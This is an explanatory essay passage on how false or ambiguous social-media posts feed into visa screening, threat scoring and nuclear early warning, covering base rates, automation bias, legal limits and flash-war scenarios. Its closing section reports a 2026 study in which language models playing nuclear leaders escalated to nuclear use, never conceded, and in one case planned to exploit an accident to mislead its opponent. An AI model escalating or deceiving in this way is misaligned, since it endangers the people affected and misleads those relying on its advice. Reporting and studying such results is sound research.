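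*EMBERS at 4 years* (2016) adds an assessment of how well the system forecast rare and surprising events. The EMBERS results are now mainly of historical interest because the system depended on cheap access to Twitter data, which the company ended in 2023, and its language software predates modern language models. A newer system might read posts much more accurately, but it would need its own live test with an independent scorer, because nobody can infer its accuracy from EMBERS.

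### From forecasting crowds to scoring people

In 2017 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, asked companies to automate the screening of foreign visitors by searching social media and the rest of the internet. This plan came closest to letting software make the decision. ICE called for "determinations via automation" of whether someone would become a "positively contributing member of society", according to agency documents quoted by Common Dreams (2017). CDT (2018), a digital-rights group that opposed the plan, wrote that the software would automatically flag 10,000 people a year for deportation investigations or refusal of visas and other benefits.

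A target of 10,000 flags a year produces errors however good the software is. If only 50 of the people screened in a year were dangerous, at least 9,950 of the flags would be for harmless people. ICE's acting director said that senior analysts reviewed leads before investigators used them, so a flag would probably not have led directly to deportation.

More than 100 organisations and technology experts objected, and in May 2018 ICE dropped the requirement for machine learning, according to Human Rights Watch (2018), which had joined the campaign. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an ICE spokeswoman said the programme had shifted "from a technology-based contract to a labor contract". The monitoring continued under a new name. Sharma (2019) reports that General Dynamics, a defence company, won a $113 million contract for it that August.

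A month later the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, paid for another attempt at scoring. Motherboard's *‘Night Fury’* describes a contract worth up to $3.4 million for the University of Alabama at Birmingham to develop a "risk score" for accounts that might support terrorism. The university would also find related accounts and Facebook groups automatically and continually send DHS lists. DHS stopped the work in October 2019. It is unclear from the documents Motherboard saw what officials would have done about a high score.

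After shootings in El Paso and Dayton in August 2019, President Trump asked the Justice Department to work with social media companies on tools that could detect mass shooters before they struck. He did not say who would receive the alerts or what would happen next. A month earlier, the FBI had invited bids for a service to warn it of threats on social media. After the shootings, a private foundation also suggested that the White House fund research into whether data from phones and smartwatches could predict violence, but the project doesn't seem to have gone ahead.

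### Screening visitors in 2025 and 2026

The largest programmes now in use seem to rely on officers who read profiles. Since 2019 nearly 15 million visa applicants a year have had to list their social media accounts, according to Just Security's *The Government’s Unexplained Reversal on Social Media Disclosure Requirements* (2026), by a member of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which opposes these policies. For some types of visa, officers also review an applicant's "online presence". The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) extended this review to foreign journalists and some Canadian and Mexican professionals from 1 October. The review already covered students, skilled workers on H-1B visas and many others. The department tells the new groups to make all their profiles public, but its announcement does not mention automated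 scoring.

A December 2025 cable quoted by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project instructs visa officers to check the CVs and LinkedIn profiles of H-1B applicants for work such as fact-checking and content moderation. If officers find evidence that an applicant took part in censoring Americans, they "should pursue a finding that the applicant is ineligible". Officers make the finding, but under instructions about what to conclude from the evidence.

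Officials also respond to opinions that contain no threat of violence. In October 2025 the State Department confirmed that it had revoked the visas of six foreigners over remarks about the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, according to Business Today's *US to screen social media of foreign journalists applying for visas*. DHS has said that it screens for "anti-Americanism" and counts such posts against applicants for immigration benefits.

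It is less clear how much governments rely on software for these assessments. The news site Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search student visa holders' posts for apparent support for Hamas. Motherboard had earlier reported that Customs and Border Protection analysed travellers' social media with an AI tool called Babel X. Computer Weekly's *The ethical challenges of America's social media vetting policy* describes AI as a likely way to handle the extra data, but doesn't confirm its use. The State Department says only that officers use "a variety of methods".

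The best-known proposal would affect visitors from 42 countries who can travel to the United States without a visa but need an online permit called an ESTA. The ESTA form has had an optional social media question since 2016. In December 2025, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) announced that it would make the question compulsory and have it cover the previous five years. Computer Weekly wrote that the White House budget office had already approved the plan through an emergency procedure. A year later, *The ESTA social media requirement is still a proposal* (van der Velde, 2026) found no such approval in the public records. CBP's website still described the question as optional.

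CBP may not intend to check everyone's posts. *Millions of travelers could skip visiting the US* (Bonner, 2026) reports that, according to a Florida hotel association, officials privately told it CBP would collect account names but not review every applicant's activity. A CBP official later told a travel conference that the plan was "not focused on everyone". People or software would then have to choose whose posts to read, and CBP has not explained how.

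### Why most alerts can be false

Dangerous people are so rare that even very accurate software would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose a system screens 10 million accounts, of which 10 belong to people planning an attack, and that it catches 99% of real threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would produce about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,000 would be correct.

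The base rate is how common the thing being looked for is in the whole population searched, here one in a million. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of threats that the system catches and *f* the share of harmless accounts that it flags, the share of alerts that are right is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Changing one number at a time shows what matters. The system catches 99% of threats in every row.

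| Real threats among 10 million | Harmless accounts flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 50% |

Catching the last 1% of threats would barely change the share of alerts that are right. The rate of false flags would have to fall a thousandfold before half of the alerts were right. The last row also helps explain why EMBERS did so well. The countries it covered had hundreds of protests a month, so a warning had a fair chance of matching one. An attacker among millions of travellers is much harder to find, and EMBERS's 69% doesn't measure how well software would do that.

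The action threshold for trades, *L*/(*G* + *L*), also applies to threat alerts, with *G* as the benefit of acting on a true alert and *L* as the harm of acting on a false one. If one alert in 1,000 is true, acting on an alert is worthwhile only if *G* is at least about 1,000 times *L*. Having an analyst spend ten minutes on a file that might prevent a murder easily meets that condition. An armed raid is much harder to justify because it can itself kill someone.

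About 14.5 million people apply for an ESTA each year, according to a comment opposing the new rule by the Brennan Center (2026), a legal advocacy group. If screening wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, that would be about 14,500 people a year. The comment also cites a calculation by the Cato Institute, a think tank, that one in 13.9 billion visa-free travellers between 2002 and 2024 was a deadly terrorist. That figure can't be a count of travellers, because 23 years of applications at the current rate would total only about 330 million, but the true share of deadly terrorists is still likely to be tiny.

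Records of real screening systems are scarce, but the European Union has published some figures on its screening of airline passenger data. Automated checks compare these data with police databases and risk criteria. In a 2022 ruling, the EU's Court of Justice noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019. Travel records are far more structured than jokes and arguments on social media.

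### What such systems can offer

An alert that is probably false can still be useful. In the example above, the software flags about 10,000 of 10 million accounts, and a flagged account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of belonging to an attacker, compared with one in a million for a random account. At half an hour each, reviewing the flagged accounts would take 5,000 hours, or about a year's work for three analysts. Reviewing all 10 million would take nearly 3,000 analysts a year.

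Careful review improves the odds further. If analysts dismiss 99% of the false alerts and keep 90% of the true ones, about 100 false alerts and 9 true ones remain. About one in 12 is then true, which may justify a phone call or a visit by an officer who knows how weak the evidence is.

Some attackers announce their plans. The gunman in El Paso appears to have posted a statement online about 20 minutes before the first emergency call. Software might have found it in seconds, whereas a person would have needed luck. But officers would then have had about 20 minutes to establish whether the post was genuine, who wrote it and where he was. Like traders, they would have had to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

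Identifying who wrote a threatening post and getting the warning to the right office are often harder than finding the post. In September 2017 a YouTube user told the FBI about a comment in which someone using the name Nikolas Cruz wrote that he would become a "professional school shooter". The FBI said it could not identify him. In January 2018 a caller warned the bureau about Cruz by name, and staff failed to pass the warning to the local office. In February he killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Better identification might have helped with the first warning, but a system that added thousands of false alerts to the queue could have made staff more likely to mishandle the second.

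The published results of screening are weak. DHS ran four pilot programmes that checked refugees' social media. In a 2016 briefing quoted by the Brennan Center, the department reported that in three of them the accounts gave no clear sign of a security risk, even when other checks had flagged the applicant as a possible threat. The fourth found nothing damaging about anyone. This suggests that the example's 99% catch rate is far too high, at least for the methods of the time. A 2017 DHS privacy review found that the department relied on a few anecdotes and had no proper way to measure whether social media helped it judge ESTA applicants.

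In 2021 emails that the Knight Institute obtained in court, intelligence officials also said that visa applicants' account names added "no value" to screening. The Knight Institute and the Brennan Center both campaign against these programmes and choose their quotations accordingly, but the words are the government's own. DHS could respond with figures on how often social media revealed a real threat that other checks had missed, but the Brennan Center says DHS has never published such evidence.

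### Jokes, false accounts and silence

Sarcasm can be mistaken for a threat, as Chambers found, and so can slang. Modern language models probably wouldn't classify a comedian's plan to "kill" at a theatre as a threat, but they are still likely to make more mistakes with languages and dialects that are rare in their training data. Those mistakes would mostly affect particular groups, so most of the false alerts could be about one community even if the average error rate looked acceptable.

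Location can be just as uncertain. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that only about 5% of tweets carried exact coordinates, and that the people who sent them tended to be better off. EMBERS had to infer the location of the rest from the user's profile or the text of the tweet, so it could easily count someone in Madrid who wrote about a protest in Caracas as being in Caracas.

Anyone who knows how a system works can try to trigger it. EMBERS's planned-protest model ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets to avoid false alarms. That would filter out a stray remark, but someone with 20 fake accounts could retweet a post enough to get it through. Systems that score individuals are open to a nastier attack, in which someone opens an account in an enemy's name and posts threats. These posts may read exactly like real threats, so the analyst has to find out who controls the account, just as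 a trader has to find out whether a company really announced a recall.

An attacker can leave an account off the form or delete it, so compulsory disclosure works best on honest people, including those whose views might count against them. The Brennan Center cites studies in which people who expected government surveillance censored themselves online, even if they said they had nothing to hide. In a travel industry survey reported by Bonner, a third of respondents said the ESTA rule would make them less likely to visit the United States. Respondents may not act as they said they would, and the industry has an interest in a large figure.

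Some categories have no right answer to measure errors against. Analysts can check later whether a protest happened, but there is no agreed test of who is "anti-American" or a "positively contributing member of society". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center made this objection to Night Fury, pointing out that "pro-terrorist" has no concrete definition either. Software trained on officials' past decisions could reproduce them accurately, but that wouldn't be evidence that the people officials refused were dangerous.

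### When reviewers defer to the score

Human review corrects false alerts only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software. Psychologists call the tendency to trust software too much automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed some of its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. The participants were not intelligence analysts, but they had better evidence than an analyst who has only a few ambiguous posts.

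Spain's police use the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. It scores officers' answers to a questionnaire and does not use social media data. An outside audit in 2022 found that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. They may have deferred to the score, or it may usually have been right. To tell which, a researcher would have to give officers some deliberately wrong scores and count how many they changed.

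Officers also have an incentive to defer to the score. If they dismiss a high score and turn out to be wrong, they may have to explain a death, but they rarely hear about a false score they accepted, because the refused visitor stays at home. In the earlier example, the agency could truthfully say that a person had reviewed every case even if reviewers dismissed only half of the false alerts. That would leave 5,000 false alerts, and only one in 500 of the remaining alerts would be correct.

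An agency could reduce the problem by asking reviewers to judge the posts before they see the score, or by mixing in test cases with known answers. EMBERS kept an audit trail that let an analyst trace a warning back to the messages behind it, but analysts still need time to check those messages.

### Legal limits

American law limits what agencies may ask on forms more clearly than what they may do with public posts. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, the White House Office of Management and Budget must find that a new question has "practical utility", meaning actual, not merely theoretical, usefulness. In April 2021 the office rejected a DHS plan to ask for account names on immigration forms, partly because the department had not shown that the question had practical utility (Office of Management and Budget, 2021). It also noted that the president had withdrawn the order behind the plan.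 In 2023 CBP made the ESTA question optional after a similar review.

This limit depends on who runs the budget office. In February 2026 the office approved a plan nearly identical to the one it had rejected five years earlier, and Just Security notes that it gave no public explanation. Documented's *How USCIS Aims to Expand Social Media Surveillance of Immigrants* reports that the approval lasts one year. The Knight Institute sued for the records in August, and the case was still open on 1 October (Wang 2026, *Knight First Amendment Institute v. Office of Management and Budget*).

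The Privacy Act generally bars federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their right to free speech, but it protects only citizens and permanent residents and has exceptions for law enforcement. The legal scholar Margaret Hu argues that a 2017 Department of Homeland Security plan to collect social media data needed express permission from Congress because it would cover citizens as well as foreigners.

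Constitutional protection is weakest for people outside the United States. Courts rarely overturn a visa refusal if the government gives a legitimate reason. People already in the country have more protection. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian views.

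In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip that a person was carrying a gun did not by itself justify stopping and searching him. A high threat score based on one anonymous post seems similar to such a tip, though a court might treat a score based on several sources differently. The ruling doesn't prevent officers from knocking on a door and asking questions.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on verifiable facts about a crime. The act also classes many systems that assess the risk posed by travellers as high-risk, but the detailed duties for these systems do not apply yet. It exempts systems used exclusively for national security or defence, so an intelligence agency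 could use software that the act bans police from using.

EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. In a 2023 case about credit ratings, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as such a decision if whoever receives it "draws strongly" on it, so having a person approve every score does not necessarily avoid the rule. Separate rules govern the police, so the judgment may not apply to them in the same way. In its 2022 ruling on passenger data, the same court required a person to review each match before the authorities act against a passenger, and barred self-learning software that could change the criteria without human control.

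## How a false post could lead to military action

No court reviews a missile warning before a government responds to it, so few of the legal checks on visa refusals and arrests would apply to a military mistake based on a false post.

Suppose thousands of people on an island post that missiles are heading towards them, when there are none. The posts could contribute to a military response by a nearby nuclear-armed country in three ways.

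| Route | What happens | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Warning staff count the posts as evidence of an attack | No known case |
| Interpretation | The posts make an ambiguous sensor alarm look real | No known case with social media, though other false information has had this effect |
| Pressure | The posts reach leaders or voters, who threaten or demand retaliation | A minister made a nuclear threat in 2016, but no known use of force followed |

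Governments keep most of their warning records secret, so there may be cases that outsiders have never heard of.

### Posts as data and as confirmation

The most detailed discussion of how posts might affect missile warning took place at a workshop in October 2018, organised by the Nautilus Institute, a Californian research group that studies nuclear risks in Asia, and two partners. According to the workshop's report, *Social Media Storms and Nuclear Early Warning Systems* (Technology for Global Security, 2019), Twitter feeds ran on monitors in the operations room of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces. They appeared beside images of missile trajectories, but the feeds' role in assessing threats was unknown. The participants assumed that posts had only a marginal influence and that no commander would act on them alone, but conceded that this might be wrong.

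The United States is better able than some other countries to check a false post before acting on it. *Reducing the Risk that Social Media Storms Trigger Nuclear War* (Hayes, 2018) points out that American officers can compare a burst of posts with satellite and radar data almost immediately. North Korea has no long-range sensors, so a post might be its first sign of approaching bombers.

In a country with good sensors, a post is more likely to matter by changing how officers interpret an alarm. American staff dealt with 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, almost three a week. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a training tape at a radar station showed a missile coming from Cuba just as a satellite passed overhead, which seemed to confirm the missile.

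Posts could provide the same kind of false confirmation. Suppose a satellite alarm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real, and posts about missiles are 20 times as likely to appear during an attack as at other times. The posts raise the chance to about 2%. But if tension is so high that officers already put the chance at 1 in 10, the same posts raise it to 69%.

This calculation is valid only if the posts are independent of the alarm. If people are posting because the government has just sent an alert to their phones, the posts add no information, and the chance should stay at 1 in 10. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account made a similar mistake in April 2025, when he took a price rise as confirmation of the headline that had probably caused it.

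Warning staff have little time to find out where posts came from. According to Technology for Global Security, it takes at least 13 minutes to detect a launch, check it by radar, brief the president and reach a decision. Launching a response takes at least another four minutes. A missile fired from another continent can take 30 minutes to arrive, which leaves at most 13 minutes to spare. One fired from a nearby submarine can arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, before a response can be launched.

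### The false alarms of 2017 and 2018

The workshop drew on several false alarms from a period when the United States and North Korea were openly threatening each other with nuclear weapons. Shortly after midnight on 15 August 2017, two radio stations on Guam, an American island in the Pacific, accidentally broadcast a "civil danger warning". North Korea had threatened a few days earlier to fire missiles into the sea nearby.

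On 21 September, American military families in South Korea received fake text and Facebook messages ordering them to leave the country. US Forces Korea denied that the order was real, and counterintelligence officers began an investigation.

On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The governor learned within two minutes that the alert was false. He took another 15 minutes to say so on Twitter, partly because he had forgotten his login details. A correction reached people's phones 38 minutes after the alert, by which time a real missile would have landed. Three days later NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, mistakenly announced a North Korean missile launch and corrected itself within minutes.

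Only the evacuation order began as a fabricated message. The other three alarms began as mistakes by broadcasters or officials, and social media users then spread them. A system limited to official sources would have rejected the evacuation order but accepted the Hawaii alert.

Hayes considers the evacuation order the most dangerous of the four, because North Korean analysts probably treat the departure of American civilians as a sign that the United States is about to attack. North Korea also knew it had not fired at Hawaii, but had no direct knowledge of American evacuation plans. There is no public evidence that North Korea put its forces on higher alert in response.

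A joke could also be misunderstood. In December 2017 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had just launched a rocket over California, described the rocket's trail on Twitter as a "nuclear alien UFO from North Korea". Hayes suggests that North Korean officials might have taken this for a message from the US government, because everyone important in their own rocket industry works for Kim Jong Un. This is speculation, and Hayes acknowledges that nobody knows how North Korea interprets such posts.

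### A minister replies to a fake story

The clearest case of a leader reacting to false news came in December 2016. The website AWD News published a made-up threat by Israel's defence minister to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. On 23 December Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, replied on Twitter that Israel had forgotten that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry tweeted the next day that the statement "was never said", according to TRT World's *Pakistani defence minister falls victim to fake news*.

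The story contained obvious errors. IBTimes UK's *Pakistan defence minister issues nuclear threat against Israel* noted that the story quoted Moshe Ya'alon, who had left office in May. Its first paragraph also contradicted its headline, according to Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016).

A quick search does not always expose a false story. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* describes one about nuclear weapons in Romania that was the top search result on the subject. Denials were fewer and appeared further down.

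Asif's tweet shows that a fabricated story can lead a senior official to make a nuclear threat. It is much weaker evidence that such a story could lead to a launch, because Pakistan's defence minister cannot order one alone and no reports suggest that Pakistani forces moved.

Similar falsehoods spread in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. Indian television channels wrongly reported an attack on the port of Karachi. Social media users claimed that India had hit a nuclear site at Kirana Hills in Pakistan and that radiation was leaking. India's air force denied striking the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked. After the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in the Senate by quoting a fake front page of a British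 newspaper.

There is no public evidence that any of these stories led to a strike, or that any false post did during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

### The workshop's scenarios

Participants in the 2018 workshop developed four fictional crises, all set in 2021, and looked for ways to stop each one.

| Crisis | Part played by posts | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| United States and North Korea | South Korean marines shoot down an airliner by mistake. Confused reports blame the North, and a fake evacuation order spreads | A joint fact-finding mission and joint press conferences |
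| India and Pakistan | Militants claim to have stolen nuclear weapons. Sailors' messages to their families reveal that a nuclear-armed submarine is about to sail | Platforms slow down traffic but let through approved scientists and officials |
| NATO and Russia | Unverified posts say that missiles are flying towards American cities, and US sensors seem to agree | A new international body that checks sensor data and sends the same findings to every side |
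| China, Taiwan and the United States | Rumours say that American nuclear weapons are back in Taiwan. A satellite then detects two Chinese missiles | China silences aggressive posts at home and sends messages through trusted intermediaries |

In the Taiwan scenario, the CIA also has to interpret an absence of posts. It finds none from people living under the missiles' path, which could mean that there are no missiles and the satellite is wrong, or that Chinese censors have removed the posts. Hayes likewise warns that a sudden silence on social media could look like preparation for an attack.

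In all four crises, the remedies included conversations between people the leaders already trusted. The scenarios can't show how likely these events are, because their writers had to make social media important to the plot. Some of the background is also far-fetched, such as a heatwave that kills 100 million people.

The report also considers it inevitable that people will try to provoke nuclear attacks through social media and that they will reach some of the officials who assess warnings. Its evidence is campaigns against vaccines and against Jewish journalists. Those campaigns are good evidence that small groups can reach large audiences, but they had months or years to change people's minds. A false report of an attack would have to convince officials who would check it against radar data within minutes.

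### When leaders read and write the posts

*Three Tweets to Midnight*, a book of essays, deals mainly with leaders and the public. Its opening chapter, *Retweets to Midnight* (Jablanski, Lin and Trinkunas, 2020), describes how the Cuban Missile Crisis might have unfolded with social media. President Kennedy deliberated in secret for several days before he told the public about the Soviet missiles. Today, amateur analysts might find the missiles first in commercial satellite images. Officials who wanted an invasion might pressure the president by leaking their plan.

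That delay may have prevented a nuclear war. Kennedy's military chiefs recommended invading Cuba, and he did not know that Soviet forces there already had short-range nuclear weapons and permission to use them if the Americans invaded.

Jablanski and colleagues identify two ways social media could make such a crisis worse. Leaders who read raw feeds alongside their official briefings may act on impulse, and a public that dislikes inaction may push them to respond too soon. The chapter also reports a case, which Jeffrey Lewis describes elsewhere in the book, where officials seem to have deceived their own side. Official Russian sources spread stories that the United States could convert its missile defences in Poland and Romania to hold nuclear missiles and use them to kill Russia's leaders. Lewis regards the stories as false and found that Russian arms negotiators came to believe them.

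The evidence about public opinion is weaker. The paper calls it "suggestive, but not dispositive", and notes that social media may reveal existing opinions instead of changing them.

*Escalation by Tweet* (Williams and Drew, 2020) examines what officials posted during crises between 2018 and early 2020. Its main example is the crisis that began with an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad on 31 December 2019. On 3 January 2020, the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. By 9 January, President Trump and two members of his cabinet had sent 136 tweets about the crisis, half of them Trump's, while three Iranian leaders had sent 35.

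The United States sent conflicting messages. On 3 and 4 January the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, sent 23 tweets about his calls to world leaders, stressing that the United States wanted peace. On 4 January Trump threatened to hit 52 Iranian sites "VERY FAST AND VERY HARD". There was no American embassy in Iran where Iranian officials could ask which message to believe.

Williams and Drew warn of "collateral messaging", in which a leader writes for voters at home and a foreign government takes the words as a threat. But they conclude that tweets are unlikely to start a crisis by themselves, though tweets can speed up an existing one. The Iranian case supports this, since Iran fired missiles at American bases on 8 January in response to a killing, not a tweet. The tweets were also genuine, so they are only indirect evidence about false posts.

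Fast public messages can also help prevent a war. In 1812 a British request for peace took three weeks to reach the United States by ship, and the Americans had declared war by the time it arrived. Williams and Drew nevertheless advise officials to stop tweeting during crises, except to repeat formal statements. That would remove some confusion but leave more room for rumours.

### The flash-war argument

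People make the decisions in all these cases. Some military researchers worry more about weapons that respond to one another without waiting for a human decision. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer compared this danger to stock market flash crashes in a 2017 article in the journal *Survival*. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, discussed this kind of "flash war" at length in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

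Suppose two invented countries, Arden and Boral, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Each has programmed its drones to fire if another aircraft aims a targeting radar at them.

1. A false post says that Boral has attacked an Arden ship, and Arden's software moves its drones closer.
2. Boral's drones detect the approach and switch on their targeting radar.
3. Arden's drones fire.
4. Boral's missile batteries detect the shots and fire at the base that controls the drones.

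Every program has followed its instructions, and neither government has decided to fight. Each reaction triggers the next, as the stop orders did in the crash of May 2010.

No flash war has ever occurred, as far as anyone knows. The closest evidence comes from single mistakes by highly automated weapons. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, and shot them down, killing three people. The victims' own side had fired the missiles, so the mistakes did not set off further shooting, but an enemy might have fired back.

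### Where states differ from markets

Air defences and drones can react in seconds or less, so comparing them to trading programs is reasonable. The comparison is weaker for nuclear forces, because a launch takes minutes and requires human orders, and for invasions, which take weeks to prepare. A false post is therefore more likely to cause an exchange of fire between drones than to start a larger war directly, though the exchange could give both governments a real grievance.

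Trading programs also interact far more than weapons do. In 2010 every program that traded S&P 500 futures received the same prices and could trade with any other. Rival armies' weapons mostly meet at a few borders and patrol areas, so a reaction has fewer ways to spread. But an army has almost no data on how a rival's weapons will react to its own, whereas a trading firm can test its software on years of market records.

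Most of the price fall in 2010 reversed within half an hour, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired at the American bases, an Iranian air-defence unit that expected retaliation mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. No false post was involved, but the case shows that a real crisis makes a misreading more likely, and that admitting the mistake later does little to repair the harm.

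A market's operator can halt all trading at once, as the Chicago exchange did for five seconds in 2010. Scharre points out that no one has that power in a war. The United Nations Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but it cannot make weapons stop firing, and any of its five permanent members can veto the demand.

States with good sensors can check reports better than traders can. A trader who read in 2013 that bombs had exploded at the White House had no way to check for himself and had to wait for a journalist's denial. American officers who heard the Hawaii alert could see from satellites and radar that nobody had launched a missile.

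Finally, traders can profit from correcting a mistake by buying during a panic and selling after the recovery. A general who holds fire during a false alarm avoids a disaster but gets no comparable reward, and if the alarm is real, he may lose his forces. Restraint between states therefore depends on caution and trust, which are scarcest during a crisis.

### How certain a government should be

The action threshold from earlier, *L*/(*G* + *L*), also applies to a military strike. *G* is now the benefit of striking when an attack is real, and *L* is the harm of striking when it isn't. If a wrong strike does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 999/1,000, or 99.9%. In the satellite alarm example, even the 69% that officers reached in a tense period would fall far short.

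However, a government that fears losing its weapons may value striking first much more highly. If its missiles are about to be destroyed on the ground, launching them immediately may seem its only chance to use them. The table keeps *L* at 999 and changes only *G*.

| Gain from striking at once if the attack is real | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 9 | 99.1% |
| 111 | 90% |
| 999 | 50% |

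Weapons that can survive an attack raise the threshold again. Suppose *G* is 111, but a government with submarines at sea would still get 100 of that by waiting until it was certain and then retaliating. Striking at once would gain it only 11 more, so the threshold for doing so rises from 90% to about 98.9%. A country with safe submarines therefore has much less reason to hurry than one whose missiles are all in known locations.

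Fear can also reduce *L*. Suppose a leader without submarines thinks that war is 90% likely within days whatever happens, and so counts only a tenth of the harm of a wrong strike. *L* falls to 99.9, and with *G* at 111 the threshold drops to 47%. The other side may be reasoning the same way. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how two countries that both want peace could each be tempted to attack for fear that the other is about to.

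These figures are invented, and a frightened leader may not calculate at all. Two past incidents offer some reassurance. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would have used many more. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that landed in Pakistan and took two days to admit the mistake publicly, but Pakistan did not retaliate. However, restraint succeeded in both cases, and a nuclear war that began by mistake could not have left a similar record for researchers to compare them with.

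### A nuclear crisis played by language models

In early 2026 Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, a paper that tests how language models behave under this kind of pressure. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

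On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models received them as descriptions without numbers.

The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a disobeyed order. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

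In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. The table gives the share of each model's appearances in which it reached each level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
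| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column is easy to misread because only one of the three all-out wars was chosen by a model, Gemini. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that the simulation turned into all-out war by accident.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances and lost every game against another model. In games with one, it used them every time and won 75%. A model that looks cautious in one test may be aggressive in another. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

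No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Threats rarely made the other side back down. After one side took nuclear action, its opponent became less aggressive only 25% of the time.

The accidents are most relevant to false signals because the opponent had no way to tell them from deliberate attacks. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. Gemini's reasoning, for example, was that its opponent now overestimated its recklessness, and it planned to use this to keep the territory it had gained.

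The experiment has serious limits as a guide to real crises. The games had winners, which may have encouraged risk-taking, and some instructions told a model that its opportunity might not come again. No people played the same games for comparison, but Payne cites a study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's paper had not passed peer review when Live Science reported on it in *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*. Newer models have since replaced the three in the games.

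The models also read no social media, so the results can't show whether a false post would make them escalate. Testing this would require running the same crisis with and without a fabricated report, as Wang and Saxena did with their trading agent. An official with ten minutes to make a nuclear decision might ask a language model for advice. This is a more realistic worry than a model making the decision itself, which Payne writes that nobody proposes.

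### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Warning systems reduce false alarms by using two kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect a rocket's heat and radar that tracks its path. If each gave a false alarm on one day in 1,000, and their errors were unrelated, both would give one on the same day only once in a million days. But some past false alarms came from faulty chips in equipment that both systems shared, which made the errors related. Two alarms at once may also take longer to check than a president has to decide.

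Countries with few sensors could rely on a shared warning centre. Hayes and the workshop's participants both proposed an independent body that would collect data from seismic monitors, satellites and people near launch sites, and give every government the same information. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint centre in Moscow to exchange launch data, but it never opened. Governments also have good reason to hide their mobile missiles, because an enemy who knows where they are can destroy them.

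Another safeguard is to leave the decision to people. At a meeting in Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Petrov's judgement in 1983 shows why this could matter. But the statement includes no means of verification, and it doesn't cover conventional weapons or the software used to warn leaders of an attack. A president who sees apparent missiles on a screen and has only a few minutes to decide may accept the software's warning. People can also make mistakes themselves, as they did in Hawaii and in Asif's reply to Israel.

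Hotlines let a government ask another whether a report is true. On 10 May 2025, a call between senior Indian and Pakistani officers led to the ceasefire that ended four days of fighting. However, a hotline helps only if the other side answers and is believed. In February 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In the workshop's NATO scenario, the Russian president does not answer the phone.

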